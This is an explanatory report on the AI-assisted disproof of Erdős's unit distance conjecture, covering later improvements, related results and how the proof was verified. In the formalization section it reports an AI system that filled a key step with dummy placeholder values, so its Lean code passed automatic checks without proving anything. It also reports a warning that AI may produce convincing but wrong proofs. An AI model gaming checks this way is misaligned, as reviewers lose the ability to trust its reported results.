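- 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 and 29, which ramify in Q(√D)
- 47, 71, 79, 97, 101, 107, 109, 139, 151, 163, 167 and 179, which stay prime there

The Golod–Shafarevich criterion requires 13 + 22 + 1 to be at most 12²/4. Both sides equal 36, so adding another auxiliary prime would violate the criterion. The power k is 50 for the prime 2 and falls to 6 for the largest primes, because raising k carries a larger penalty when the prime is large.

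The gain in the exponent is the ratio of two logarithms, each divided by the dimension of the lattice. The numerator comes from the guaranteed number of partners per point. The choices between prime factors contribute 9.672, the ideal classes and units subtract 5.776, and the edge of the window subtracts another 0.014, leaving 3.8822. The denominator, 275.055, comes from the bound on the number of points, and the norms of the auxiliary primes account for all but about 5 of it. The gain is therefore 3.8822/275.055, or 0.014114.

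Even this exponent beats Erdős's grid only for enormous sets. *A digestion of unit distance constructions* notes that the grid gives n^(1+c/log log n) unit distances, with c as close to log 2 as one likes. With c = log 2, n^1.014114 overtakes the grid when n has about 10^21 digits (log log n ≈ 49). An exponent of 1.03583 does so at about 10^8 digits.

### The public effort to improve the exponent

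Sawin wrote that his parameters were probably far from the best and suggested a computer search. By May 21, the day after OpenAI's announcement, several people had more than doubled his gain. The blog post *Improving the lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) used GPT 5.5 Pro to reach 1.03172. Users of the Erdős Problems forum and the question-and-answer site MathOverflow soon went further, and the public table *Erdős unit distance exponent* records their bounds. The main steps were:

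| Exponent | Who and when | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.03184 | mlewko, May 21 | 74 ramified and 1,082 auxiliary primes, found by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
| 1.03190 | spiderduckpig, May 22 | A few ramified primes replaced by larger numbers |
| 1.03335 | spiderduckpig, May 22 | A finer way of counting relations in the Galois group |
| 1.03447 | Naslund, May 22 | Better estimates for the class number and the edge of the window |
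| 1.03583 | Naslund, about May 25 | A better bound on the number of points |

Most of the early improvement came from allowing more primes to ramify. Emmerich (2026), in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*, kept Sawin's 13 ramified primes and searched for better values of everything else. His program repeatedly varied candidate parameter sets at random and selected among them. About 23,000 evaluations, which took less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer, raised the gain only from 0.01411 to 0.01526.

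The number of auxiliary primes can grow roughly as the square of the number of ramified primes. In *Optimized Certificate for the Unit Distance Problem with Extended Prime Number Range*, Cordella used the 67 odd primes from 3 to 337, which allowed 1,021 auxiliary primes and gave 1.031185. But further auxiliary primes have to be larger, so each adds less to the net gain, and each additional ramified prime increases the loss from the ideal classes. Searches within Sawin's original framework levelled off just below 1.032.

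Raising the bound further required changes to the proof. The proof of the 1.03335 bound weights relations by their depth in the group. Naslund's last improvement comes from bounding the number of points using the volume of a lattice cell, which gives a much smaller number than the kind of packing argument that Sawin and OpenAI's paper use. According to the table, Naslund produced these bounds partly with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

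As of December 2026, the best documented exponent is 1.03583, which Tao still gave as the record in July. Emmerich reports that MathOverflow posts from June gave exponents above 1.036, but does not name their authors or describe their methods.

The evidence for these bounds varies in strength. Sawin's paper contains a full proof of 1.014114, and Emmerich's program reproduces its final calculation. The exponents near 1.031 come from assuming Sawin's lemmas and changing only the finite list of primes and powers, so anyone can check them by computer. Bryan, for example, obtained 1.031035 with 50 ramified primes and calculated to 150 digits to control rounding errors. Cordella's script also confirmed his conditions. Such programs check the arithmetic but not the number theory behind it.

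The record is less secure than Sawin's smaller exponent. The bounds from 1.03335 upwards depend on new arguments as well as new numbers, and a mathematician would have to check those arguments. *Erdős unit distance exponent* marks every forum and MathOverflow bound as unverified. The table was prepared with the help of the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 and includes advice to check all its references.

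### Which values of n

Sawin's theorem applies to arbitrarily large n, but not necessarily to every n. At Thomas Bloom's suggestion, Sawin also considered how common the suitable values of n are.

The degree of his fields can be any sufficiently large power of 2. Doubling the degree squares the bound on the number of points, so for every large N there is a field whose bound lies between √N and N. This field gives a set of at most N points in which a point has, on average, at least N^(δ/2)/C others at distance 1, for some constant C.

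The set could still have far fewer than N points. If it has m points, the 4/3 upper bound allows at most about m^(1/3) unit distances per point on average, so m must be at least of order N^(3δ/2). A random subset with at least half the points also has many unit distances, so Sawin concludes that at least N^(3δ/2)/C values of n up to N are suitable, for some constant C. With his δ, N^(3δ/2) is only about N^0.021.

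A simple extra step gives a weaker bound for every large N. If the set has m points, one can place as many copies of it as fit into a total of N points, far apart, and put the remaining points anywhere. The copies use at least half of the N points, so u(N) is at least N^(1+δ/2)/C for every large N, with a new constant C. Sawin's δ makes this exponent about 1.007, so the weaker form of Erdős's conjecture fails for all large N.

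Tseng claimed a much better result of this kind on MathOverflow, with an exponent of 1.03158935 for all sufficiently large n. The table lists the claim as unverified, though Tseng has published data and code for reproducing the calculation.

### The ceiling for Sawin's method

Bloom also asked how large an exponent the method could give. Sawin's answer is at most 1 + 1/4.116, or about 1.243.

To find this ceiling, he gave every quantity its most favourable value. The relative class number cannot be less than 1, so he set it to 1. An ordinary prime p has at most f prime ideals above it in L, each of norm at least p, so he assumed every prime reaches both limits. Under these assumptions, only the primes up to 17 are worth using. The best power is 5 for the prime 2, 3 for the prime 3, 2 for the prime 5, and 1 for 7, 11, 13 and 17.

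Actual fields may fall well short of this ceiling. It ignores the loss from ideal classes, which in Sawin's example cancels more than half of what the choices contribute. Proving a lower ceiling would require showing that the relative class number must be large when many small primes split. This is difficult because number theorists cannot rule out Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to the generalized Riemann hypothesis that would make some class numbers unusually small. Sawin points out that a ceiling proved under that hypothesis would still be useful, since the method could exceed it only if the hypothesis were false.

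The ceiling of 1.243 applies to Sawin's particular way of counting points and vectors. Naslund's version changes both counts, so the ceiling does not strictly apply to it. Such a ceiling does not limit u(n) itself, because another construction might do better.

### The gap up to 4/3

Both forms of Erdős's conjecture are false, but the true exponent is unknown. The table defines it as the limit superior of log u(n)/log n, which is the smallest α such that, for every ε > 0, u(n) is below n^(α+ε) once n is large enough. Erdős's conjecture would have made it 1. It is at least 1.014114 by Sawin's theorem and at most 4/3 by the 1984 bound. If Naslund's argument is correct, the lower bound rises to 1.03583, which is still only about a tenth of the way from 1 to 4/3.

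According to *Spencer-Szemerédi-Trotter unit-distance upper bound*, a page on the website of the proof checker Lean, it is widely conjectured that the true maximum is much closer to the upper bound. No proven result settles this. According to the page, the best constant factor in the 1984 bound is due to Péter Ágoston and Dömötör Pálvölgyi.

Tao considers the upper bound extremely difficult to improve. Like Valtr, he explains why by replacing the unit circle with another curve, in his case an ordinary parabola. Two points now count as a pair when they differ by a vector (s, s²). A grid 100 points wide and 10,000 points high has n = 1,000,000 points. The vectors (1, 1), (2, 4) and so on up to (99, 9801) fit inside it and give about 41 million pairs in total. In general, a grid of width n^(1/3) and height n^(2/3) has on the order of n^(4/3) pairs, so the exponent 4/3 cannot be lowered for the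 parabola.

The disproof also prompted Senger (2026) to publish *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* on May 27, based on work he had done mostly between 2015 and 2021. He assumes that some sets have on the order of n^(4/3) unit distances and works backwards through Székely's crossing argument to find what those sets must look like. Almost all arcs between neighbouring points on the unit circles must then have about n^(2/3) crossings each, and a fixed share of the points must each be at unit distance from at least on the order of n^(1/3) others.

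Senger then reduces the problem to points in two small squares whose centres are 1 apart. He takes the two points that are closest together along any of the relevant circles. The thin crescents between the unit circles around these two points must still contain about n^(2/3) points of the set. He hoped this crowding would force another pair to be even closer, a contradiction, but could not prove it. He largely gave up after Nets Katz and Olivine Silier obtained results that appeared much stronger than his. Even if the argument had worked, it might have shown only that u(n) is smaller than every fixed multiple of n^(4/3) for large n, which would leave the exponent in the upper bound at 4/3.

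## What the method does for other problems

In the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, Thomas Bloom asks whether the disproof has taught mathematicians anything new about discrete geometry. His answer is "a moderated yes". The disproof shows that number theory bears on such questions much more than he and others had suspected, and he expected number theorists to look closely at other open problems in the following months. But the disproof contains no new geometric tools or structural results, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

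### Points with many equidistant neighbours

A remark in OpenAI's paper also disproves a related prediction that Erdős and Peter Fishburn made in 1997. They considered sets of n points in which every point has at least k others at the same distance from it, where that distance may differ from point to point. They predicted that k could be at most n^(o(1)).

Take n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, and let k be n^δ. Delete any point that has fewer than k partners at distance 1, and repeat for as long as such points exist. Each deletion removes fewer than k pairs, so even n deletions would remove fewer than n^(1+δ) pairs. The process must therefore stop while some points are left, and each of these has at least k partners. Erdős and Fishburn allowed every point its own distance, but the counterexample uses distance 1 throughout. (Morrison, in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is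 false*, a page for the proof checker Lean, credits the prediction to Erdős and Falconer instead.)

### Distinct distances

In the companion paper, Will Sawin looked at two harder problems and found serious obstacles in both. One is the distinct distances problem, where the aim is to find n points with as few different distances between them as possible.

The natural approach is to take the integers of a CM field K whose absolute value is at most R under every embedding. The squared distance between two of them is an integer of the totally real field L inside K, so the set has few distances if few integers of L can be squared distances. In the ordinary square grid, squared distances are sums of two squares, which excludes every number whose prime factorization contains 3 an odd number of times, such as 3, 6 or 12. These make up a quarter of all whole numbers. In general, a prime ideal of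 L that has norm N and stays prime in K reduces the number of possible squared distances by a factor of 1 + 1/N.

This saving has to outweigh the initial excess of candidates for squared distances over points. Before any exclusions, the candidates outnumber the points by a factor of at least 4/π per degree of L, and a larger discriminant increases this factor. In the unit distance problem, a prime that split completely doubled the number of choices per degree, whatever its size, but here a prime of size 101 reduces the number of distances by only about 1 per cent per degree.

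Even under generous assumptions, the reduction in the number of distances is far smaller than the loss from the discriminant. Suppose that all 168 primes below 1000 split completely in L and that their factors stay prime in K. This would reduce the number of distances by a factor of about 7.5 per degree. But forcing 168 primes to split in a tower over Q, while still passing the Golod–Shafarevich test, requires 28 generators, and so at least 28 ramified primes. Even if these were the smallest odd primes, the loss from the discriminant would be a factor of more than 10^11 per degree. Using more primes does not help, because the reduction per degree grows only like the logarithm of the largest prime used.

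Guth and Katz's theorem also limits what any choice of fields could achieve. For fixed R, the number of points is at most exponential in the degree. If the saving exceeded the loss by a fixed factor per degree, the points would have at most n^(1−c) different distances for some c > 0, which the theorem rules out.

### Unit distances in three dimensions

Sawin's other problem is to find how many unit distances n points can have in three-dimensional space. A cubic grid with n^(1/3) points on each side has about n²/2 pairs of points but only on the order of n^(2/3) different distances, so some distance occurs on the order of n^(4/3) times. Choosing the best distance improves this only by a factor of order log log n.

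The improvement is small because primes affect the number of ways to write m as a sum of three squares less than they do for two. For two squares, the number can double with each suitable prime factor of m. For three squares, it is typically of order √m already, and a prime p only multiplies it by 1/(1 − 1/p) or 1/(1 + 1/p), depending on how p factors in a quadratic field determined by m.

In a number field of high degree, these small factors would again have to outweigh the discriminant. Sawin considers the situation worse than for distinct distances, because some of the primes now lower the count. His calculation covers only grids built from number fields, so it does not rule out a better construction of another kind.

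### Sums and products

The first major problem resolved after the unit distance conjecture was the sum-product conjecture, which Erdős published in 1976. For a finite set A of numbers, let A + A be the set of all sums of two members and AA the set of all products of two members. The numbers from 1 to 10 have only 19 different sums but 42 different products. The ten powers of 2 from 1 to 512 have only 19 different products but 55 different sums, the most that ten numbers can have. The conjecture is that the two counts cannot both be low: the larger is always at least |A|^(2−o(1)), where |A| is the number of members of A.

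Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, constructed arbitrarily large finite sets A of real numbers for which the number of distinct sums and the number of distinct products are both at most |A|^(2−c), with a fixed c > 0. They sketch a calculation that gives c ≥ 0.00000087 and could easily be improved. The best lower bound on the larger of the two counts has an exponent only slightly above 4/3, so the gap between the bounds is still wide.

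They started from an example by Antal Balog and Trevor Wooley, who multiplied every member of a short geometric progression G by every member of an interval P. If G consists of k powers of 2, the resulting set A has fewer products than the maximum by a factor of order k. But the largest member of G is 2^(k−1), which spreads A out and allows many more sums. The number of sums stays low only if k is at most of order log |A|, so the example reduces the number of products by only a logarithmic factor.

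In a totally real field of degree d, units (integers whose inverses are also integers of the field) can replace the powers of 2. If the root discriminant is bounded, at least (cY)^(d−1) units have absolute value between e^(−Y) and e^Y under every embedding, for some constant c > 0. Let G be the set of these units, and let P be a set of about X^d integers of the field whose embeddings all lie close to X. Multiplying them gives a set A with three properties:

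- The number of members of A is exponential in d.
- The number of products is below |A|² by a factor of at least 2^d, once Y is a large enough constant.
- The number of sums is at most (Ce^Y)^d·|A| for some constant C, and this is below |A|^(1+ε) once X is large enough.

X and Y stay fixed while d grows, so the saving of 2^d is a fixed power of |A|. The unit distance proof inspired this step. The fields are also of the same general kind, but no primes have to split and the argument does not use the class number. Jacques Martinet had constructed suitable fields by 1978.

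The argument also requires that different choices of a unit and an integer give different products. If two choices gave the same product, the ratio of the two integers would be a unit u close to 1 under every embedding. Then u² + u^(−2) − 2 would be an integer of the field that is at least 0 and less than 1 under every embedding. The product of its values must be a whole number, so one of them is 0, and u is 1 or −1. GPT-5.5 Pro suggested this short argument, which replaced a harder theorem. Bloom and colleagues describe the rest of the proof as almost entirely human and say they used the model as a sounding board early on.

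Schildkraut (2026), one of the four co-authors, presented the disproof at Stanford on May 28, eight days after OpenAI's announcement. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026), which followed in July, reports proofs that an AI agent produced and the paper's human author then checked. The human disproof had been public for more than a month by then, so these proofs are weaker evidence of discovery than OpenAI's original run.

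The construction also works outside the real numbers. It gives counterexamples in arithmetic modulo p for every sufficiently large prime p. For power series over a field with 1,024 elements, the exponent falls to 1.906. Erdős had conjectured an exponent close to k for sums and products of k numbers at a time. The new sets of real numbers reduce it to the order of log k/log log k.

The conjecture remains open for whole numbers, which were Erdős's main interest, and for number fields of bounded degree. *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (October 2026) finds that sets built by this kind of multiplication inside one fixed field obey the conjecture. Counterexamples of this kind therefore need fields of growing degree, as they do for unit distances.

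### One framework for the constructions

In a June paper, Cosmin Pohoata of Emory University proposed names for the two ways of enlarging such sets. Horizontal amplification uses more primes, and vertical amplification uses fields of higher degree. The paper gives a counterexample for the Elekes–Rónyai problem, which concerns how few values a polynomial in two variables can take on a finite grid.

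In *A digestion of unit distance constructions*, posted on July 3, Terence Tao uses these terms to compare three unit distance constructions. Erdős's grid uses horizontal amplification, the construction by OpenAI's model uses vertical amplification, and Mythos's construction, as Tao presents it, uses both. Tao can imagine a history in which somebody found this intermediate construction first, as a natural modification of Erdős's grid, and then improved it to a fixed power by adding Golod–Shafarevich towers.

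Tao wanted to use as little algebraic number theory as possible. His version of the intermediate construction adjoins i and the square roots of several primes to Q, and it does not need a prime that splits completely. It works with any prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 and is not one of the primes under the square roots. If all the square roots exist modulo p, a field of degree D provides D/2 conjugate pairs to choose from. Otherwise it provides D/4, which is still enough to refute the stronger form of Erdős's conjecture. Tao used AI tools for first summaries of the proofs and for explanations of the number theory.

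### Repeated distances in every large subset

A set with many unit distances may still have subsets with none. In *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances*, Lee, Pohoata and Zhu (2026) constructed, for some fixed δ > 0 and every n, a set of n points in which every subset A with at least two points has some distance that occurs at least on the order of |A|²/n^(1−δ) times. Taking A to be the whole set gives another disproof of the unit distance conjecture.

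This result settles two further questions. Suppose A contains no isosceles triangles, counting three equally spaced points on a line as one. Then no point of A has two others at the same distance, so no distance can occur more than |A| times when each pair counts in both directions. The lower bound then implies that A has at most on the order of n^(1−δ) points. Erdős conjectured in 1980 that point sets with this limit on their isosceles-free subsets exist. Similarly, a subset in which no distance occurs twice has at most on the order of n^(1/2−δ/2) points. David Conlon, Jacob Fox and others had asked whether every set of n points in the plane contains such a subset with n^(1/2−o(1)) points, and the answer is no. The answers are different on a line, where every set of n points has a subset of size n^(1−o(1)) without isosceles triangles and a subset of order √n in which no distance occurs twice.

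The proof starts from the fact that x² + y² equals (x + 2y)(x − 2y) modulo 5. The squared distance between two grid points is therefore divisible by 5 if x + 2y leaves the same remainder for both points, or if x − 2y does. In any large set of grid points, at least about a fifth of the pairs agree in x + 2y, and the same is true for x − 2y. If few pairs agree in both, nearly two fifths of the squared distances are divisible by 5, compared with one fifth of all whole numbers, so the squared distances are concentrated on fewer values. If many pairs agree in both, many squared distances are divisible by 25, which the proof also takes into account.

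With k suitable primes, the crowding makes some distance occur about 2^k times as often as expected from the basic count. If those primes split completely in a totally real field of degree d, the factor becomes about 2^(kd), which can outweigh the loss from the discriminant. The argument takes its fields from the unit distance proof but does not need class numbers. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna's work provides the other requirement, enough split primes in a tower whose root discriminant is already fixed. In the companion paper's tower, 25 such primes would be enough.

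The joint paper grew out of a manuscript by Sungchul Lee, who had used ChatGPT to find the result on repeated distances. Pohoata and others had independently outlined proofs of both consequences that combined number field towers with a method they had developed for subsets of the square grid. The joint paper added a single construction that gives both consequences and many unit distances, with a simpler proof.

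### Keeping points away from lines

In the minimal distance problem, n points lie in a square of side 1, each with a line drawn through it, and the aim is to keep every point as far as possible from the lines through the other points. Parallel lines through equally spaced points give a separation of 1/n. Alex Cohen, Pohoata and Dmitrii Zakharov had proved that the separation can't exceed n^(−2/3+o(1)), but the best construction reached only about n^(−0.811). Pohoata (2026), in *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem*, matched the exponent in the upper bound by constructing sets with separation at least n^(−2/3−ε) for every ε > 0 and all large n.

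The earlier construction gives each point (x, y) the label 2x − y² and draws a line through it in the direction (y, 1). Moving t steps along this line gives the point (x + ty, y + t), whose label is smaller by exactly t². The line through one point can therefore pass through another point of the set only if their labels differ by a nonzero square. So the construction needs a large set of labels in which no two differ by a nonzero square. Among the whole numbers up to N, the largest known sets of this kind have about N^0.733 members, and this limited the exponent.

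Pohoata planned to carry out the construction in number fields of high degree, with a better version of those sets, and hoped to reach n^(−4/5). GPT-5.6 Pro, a later OpenAI model, supplied the decisive idea of using integers of the field whose trace is 0. A number's trace is the sum of its values under all embeddings of the field. If two integers of trace 0 differ by z², then z² also has trace 0. In a totally real field, the trace of z² is a sum of squares of real numbers, so z must be 0. In Q(√2), for example, the integers of trace 0 are the integer multiples of √2, and no two of them differ by a nonzero square in the field.

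The condition removes only one of the field's d dimensions. The separation is then of order n^(−θ), where θ = 2/3 + 4/(9d − 6). Degree 4 gives the exponent 4/5 that Pohoata had originally hoped for, degree 5 gives about 0.769, and θ approaches 2/3 as the degree increases.

Pohoata turns the algebra into a distance with a fact that the unit distance proof also uses. The values of a nonzero integer of the field multiply to at least 1 in absolute value, so no value can be too close to 0 if the others are bounded. But he stresses that the degree plays a different role here. The field stays fixed while the set grows, and the proof needs no tower, split primes or bound on the root discriminant. Fields generated by 2cos(2π/p), for primes p, are enough.

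The same construction disproves a conjecture about points and lines in finite planes that Pohoata had made with Zach Hunter, Jacques Verstraëte and Shengtong Zhang. It also rules out one way to make progress on the Heilbronn triangle problem, which is to find how large the smallest triangle formed by n points in a square can be. The best known upper bound on that triangle's area is n^(−7/6+o(1)), and its proof relies on the 2/3 exponent. Pohoata still believes the bound can be improved, but the improvement will have to use more of the geometry.

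### How far the record supports Bloom

Later results support Bloom's "yes". The theorems about isosceles triangles and repeated distances are new facts about points in the plane, and their proofs use the same towers of fields as the unit distance proof. The sum-product result shows that fields of growing degree are useful beyond geometry. The minimal distance result supports the method itself less strongly, because it uses number fields differently, but it fits his broader point that number theory had more to offer.

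His reservation has held up too. Each of these advances comes from constructing an unusual set, and none lowers the 4/3 exponent in the upper bound for unit distances or describes what sets with many unit distances must look like. Pohoata could settle the minimal distance exponent because a matching upper bound already existed, but no matching upper bound is known for unit distances.

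## How the proof was checked

Several later results reuse parts of the unit distance proof, so an error in it could have spread to them. An AI grader assessed the model's answer, then two mathematicians at OpenAI read it. Outside experts read an edited version and wrote a shorter proof. By June 26, 2026, five weeks after the announcement, a computer had verified the theorem starting from the axioms of mathematics.

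### The AI grader and OpenAI's own readers

OpenAI has not published how often its grader approves a wrong proof, but even a low rate matters when most answers are wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are correct, and a grader approves 95 per cent of correct answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones. It then approves about 10 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, so about five out of six approved proofs are wrong. The wrong proofs it approves will also tend to be the most convincing ones, so the next reader will find their errors harder to spot.

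Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke could catch mistakes in the counting or the geometry, but the existence of the number fields depends on a specialized part of number theory, so they asked Daniel Litt about that part. They also had reason to ask someone outside their own company, which stood to gain if the proof was found correct.

Some formulas in the model's answer are damaged in OpenAI's reprint. For example, where the root discriminant of K should be at most 2 times that of F, a comma replaces the multiplication sign. An expert can easily correct this, and the rewrite with Codex tidied up the text before outsiders saw it. But rewriting by an AI system can also hide a gap in the proof under fluent prose. Strictly speaking, the outside experts approved only the edited version, though anyone can now compare it with the original.

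### What the nine mathematicians did

The companion paper by Alon and colleagues has nine authors, who did not all check the same thing. It consists of a joint proof followed by signed comments, which show roughly what each person contributed.

| Mathematician | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Noga Alon | Described the problem's history and its standing in combinatorics |
| Thomas Bloom | Traced Erdős's statements and prizes, and explained why people had missed the construction |
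| Timothy Gowers | Discussed how hard the proof was to find; says he lacks the background to assess it in detail |
| Daniel Litt | Checked the proof's correctness at OpenAI's request |
| Will Sawin | Simplified the proof to a single split prime, explained why a fixed field gives no gain, and tried to extend the method to two other problems |
| Arul Shankar | Compared the proof with Erdős's and studied the chain of thought |
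| Jacob Tsimerman | Described the difficulties of the construction, having once looked for a counterexample himself |
| Victor Wang | Connected the problem to sums of higher powers, described how the checking went, and raised the terms on which AI companies use mathematicians' work |
| Melanie Matchett Wood | Discussed the missing references to earlier work and the risk of convincing but wrong AI proofs |

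All nine signed a paper whose abstract calls its proof "human-verified", so they share responsibility for it, but the paper does not say who checked which step. Only Litt describes being asked to check the original proof. He writes that he soon became convinced and spent much of the following weekend on possible improvements and variants. Sawin, Shankar and Tsimerman discuss the mathematics in enough detail to show that they had worked through it. Bloom calls the original proof "completely valid", but does not say whether he checked the number theory himself.

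### A second proof

Reading a proof line by line can miss errors, because a wrong sentence can seem plausible. Someone who writes a new proof has to find a reason for every step. Where the new proof takes a different route, a flaw in the original does not carry over.

The companion paper's route differs in several places. Its tower starts from the rational numbers instead of a cubic field, and it needs one split prime, whereas the model's argument may need tens of thousands. It also replaces the model's count of ideals with a ready-made bound on the class number, from a paper by Armand Borel and Gopal Prasad. If the model had made a mistake in any of these parts, the theorem would still be true. (ChatGPT helped to find the reference to Borel and Prasad, so even this stage was not entirely free of AI.)

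The new proof also uses more general statements. The model's argument produces numbers of absolute value 1 in fields of the form L(i), with two choices for each pair of prime ideals. The corresponding lemma in the companion paper applies to every number field closed under complex conjugation and allows any powers of the prime ideals.

People can test a general statement on cases where they already know the answer, so it is easier to refute if it is false. For Q(i), the lemma gives the vectors behind Erdős's grid. In a totally real field, where every ideal equals its conjugate, the lemma guarantees nothing, and the only elements of absolute value 1 are 1 and −1. In a field that is closed under conjugation but neither totally real nor CM, the lemma gives a finite lower bound on the number of such elements, and there are infinitely many. A serious mistake in the count would probably have shown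 up in one of these cases.

The two proofs are not fully independent. The nine mathematicians had seen the model's argument. Both proofs also sort ideals into classes and depend on theorems Golod and Shafarevich proved in the 1960s. Sawin's paper with an explicit exponent later reworked almost every estimate. Terence Tao's *A digestion of unit distance constructions* went further and replaced the classes with a count of short vectors.

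Experts can still miss small errors. One sentence in the companion paper forms the point set from U_Λ, the set of unit vectors, when it should use Λ, the whole lattice. A mathematician can tell what was meant, but a computer check would fail until someone corrected the sentence.

### What the formal theorem says

Lean is a programming language in which proofs are written as code. A small central program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. It cannot check whether the statement being proved is the one people care about.

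Morrison had written a formal statement of this problem for a public collection of Lean challenges. The statement is that there is a δ > 0 such that, for every N, some set of n ≥ N points in the plane has at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. This is the main theorem of OpenAI's paper.

Morrison also specifies which distance the statement uses. Lean's default distance between two pairs of real numbers is the larger of the two coordinate differences, and with that distance the theorem is easy. If half of n points lie on a vertical segment of length 1 and the other half lie on a copy of that segment moved 1 to the right, every point in one half is exactly 1 from every point in the other, which gives n²/4 unit distances. Lean's kernel would accept a proof that used this distance, but the proof would have no bearing on Erdős's conjecture.

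### From two assumptions to none

No Lean proof accompanied the May announcement. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who has promoted Lean for years, writes in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that Michael Freedman told him on May 26 that Logical Intelligence had formalized OpenAI's paper. Freedman, a Fields medallist, is chief science officer of Logical Intelligence.

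Logical Intelligence published its announcement, *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026), two days later. Its AI system, Aleph Prover, had produced 33,087 lines of Lean. The code assumed two theorems without proving them, the Golod–Shafarevich criterion and Shafarevich's upper bound on the number of relations. At the start, it had assumed about 30.

Both assumed theorems were in textbooks but not in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Lean's kernel accepts an assumed theorem as written, so it cannot detect a mistake in the statement, and a false assumption can make anything provable. After the system's first run, Buzzard found errors in how it had stated these theorems, and a second run corrected them.

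*Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a separate formalization of OpenAI's paper in 14,831 lines, with the same two assumptions. Its developers compared the statements of both assumptions with the original sources by hand. Both formalizations follow the argument in OpenAI's paper, including its tower over a cubic field, so they test parts of it that the companion paper's new proof does not.

Another attempt, described in *LeanMarathon* (2026), failed. The system was not allowed to assume any theorems, and Mathlib had almost none of the number theory the proof needed. The system represented a number field by a dummy record and completed the key step with placeholder values. The code passed the automatic checks but proved nothing about actual number fields. The run then got stuck because the later geometric steps needed properties that the dummy did not have.

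L. Alpöge's one-page disproof avoids the missing theorems by proving a weaker result. It refutes only the stronger form of the conjecture and needs no infinite class field tower. According to *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, AI systems from Anthropic, Harmonic and OpenAI formalized this disproof in one working day, on June 11, using only Lean's standard axioms.

Boris Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, produced the complete formalization on June 26. He had earlier suggested that Tsimerman look for a counterexample among number fields. Alexeev guided OpenAI's model Sol to a proof of the full theorem with nothing assumed beyond the axioms. The proof required global class field theory, which had never been formalized. Buzzard says the number theory behind the counterexample takes more than 100 pages to prove, and that formalizing the global theory had "seemed like a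 fantasy" in 2025.

Sol wrote 1.2 million lines in three weeks, about half as many as the 2.3 million in Mathlib, which took nine years to write. Buzzard ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because a Lean file can execute commands on the computer that checks it. He found that the code did prove hard theorems of class field theory. The user plby posted the code in the public repository *Erdos90*, which contains the model's original version and, with small differences, the version submitted to the collection with Morrison's statement.

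Readers can trust the result without reading all of this code. *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a November 2026 post on Buzzard's blog Xena, explains what they do need to check, starting with whether the formal statement matches the informal one. This is easy for unit distances because the statement involves only points, distances and counting. By contrast, the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

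The kernel can also have bugs, and Lean has had at least one that could make it accept a false proof. Such a bug would matter for the unit distance theorem only if the human proofs were also wrong.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, raises a more basic objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He argues that believing a theorem because Lean accepted it is still an appeal to authority, and he does not consider that he knows a result until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. That standard is within reach for this proof, which according to Wang takes a few pages for a reader who has had a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory.

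### Longer proofs and larger batches

Wang thinks the simplified argument was relatively smooth to check because it was short. If it had been somewhat longer, he writes, people might have been less willing to spend time on the details. The model's three pages were also short enough for Litt to judge quickly, and the group had a new proof ready for the announcement, a few weeks after the model's run. A correct 100-page proof could have gone unchecked for months until someone with the right knowledge read it.

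Errors are also harder to find in a long proof. Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one, and that mathematicians are not sufficiently prepared for this. A procedure that starts with an AI grader and ends with busy experts is vulnerable to this problem because persuasive errors are the most likely to pass every stage.

Computer checking is better suited to long proofs because the kernel checks every step, but hardware can limit it. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after the company lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

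OpenAI soon made formal proofs a larger part of its releases. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), from around the start of August, came with Lean code. On October 6 the company posted 722 manuscripts, about 45 per cent of which included Lean code. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, and none of them had been formalized. A reader can easily miss a wrong sign, but a formal proof of the affected theorem would not have compiled.

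The manuscripts were at different stages of verification when they appeared. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, quotes OpenAI's warning that some unformalized results "could have issues". Nine outside mathematicians explained and simplified the unit distance proof before the public saw it, which would be hard to do for hundreds of manuscripts.

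Lean code did not always cover a paper's main claim. Xena counts 290 results with code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the main theorem, and OpenAI never said it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary in the paper. Buzzard has no reason to think the remaining checks would fail, but as of mid-November nobody had done them for many of the papers.

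## What mathematicians concluded about the AI's ability

Mathematicians who read the proof agree that it is correct but disagree on what it shows about the AI's ability. Much of the discussion is about why people missed the counterexample, because one that experts overlooked by chance is weaker evidence of ability than one they could not have found.

### Why people had missed it

In the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, Bloom argues that a human discovery would have needed several unlikely things at once. A good mathematician would have had to:

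- spend significant time on the unit distance problem
- seriously try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős kept repeating that he believed it
- expect enough from other number fields to explore them at length
- know class field theory well enough to see that existing results could supply the towers

Few mathematicians knew both the problem and algebraic number theory well. Shankar and Wood, both number theorists, had never come across the problem before they saw the solution. Litt knew little more than the statement, which was on Bloom's website. Wang had heard Po-Shen Loh lecture on the problem more than ten years earlier, but the lectures covered its geometric and combinatorial sides. The people who had thought about it for decades were mostly combinatorialists, and Aaronson points out that hardly any discrete geometers are experts in algebraic number theory.

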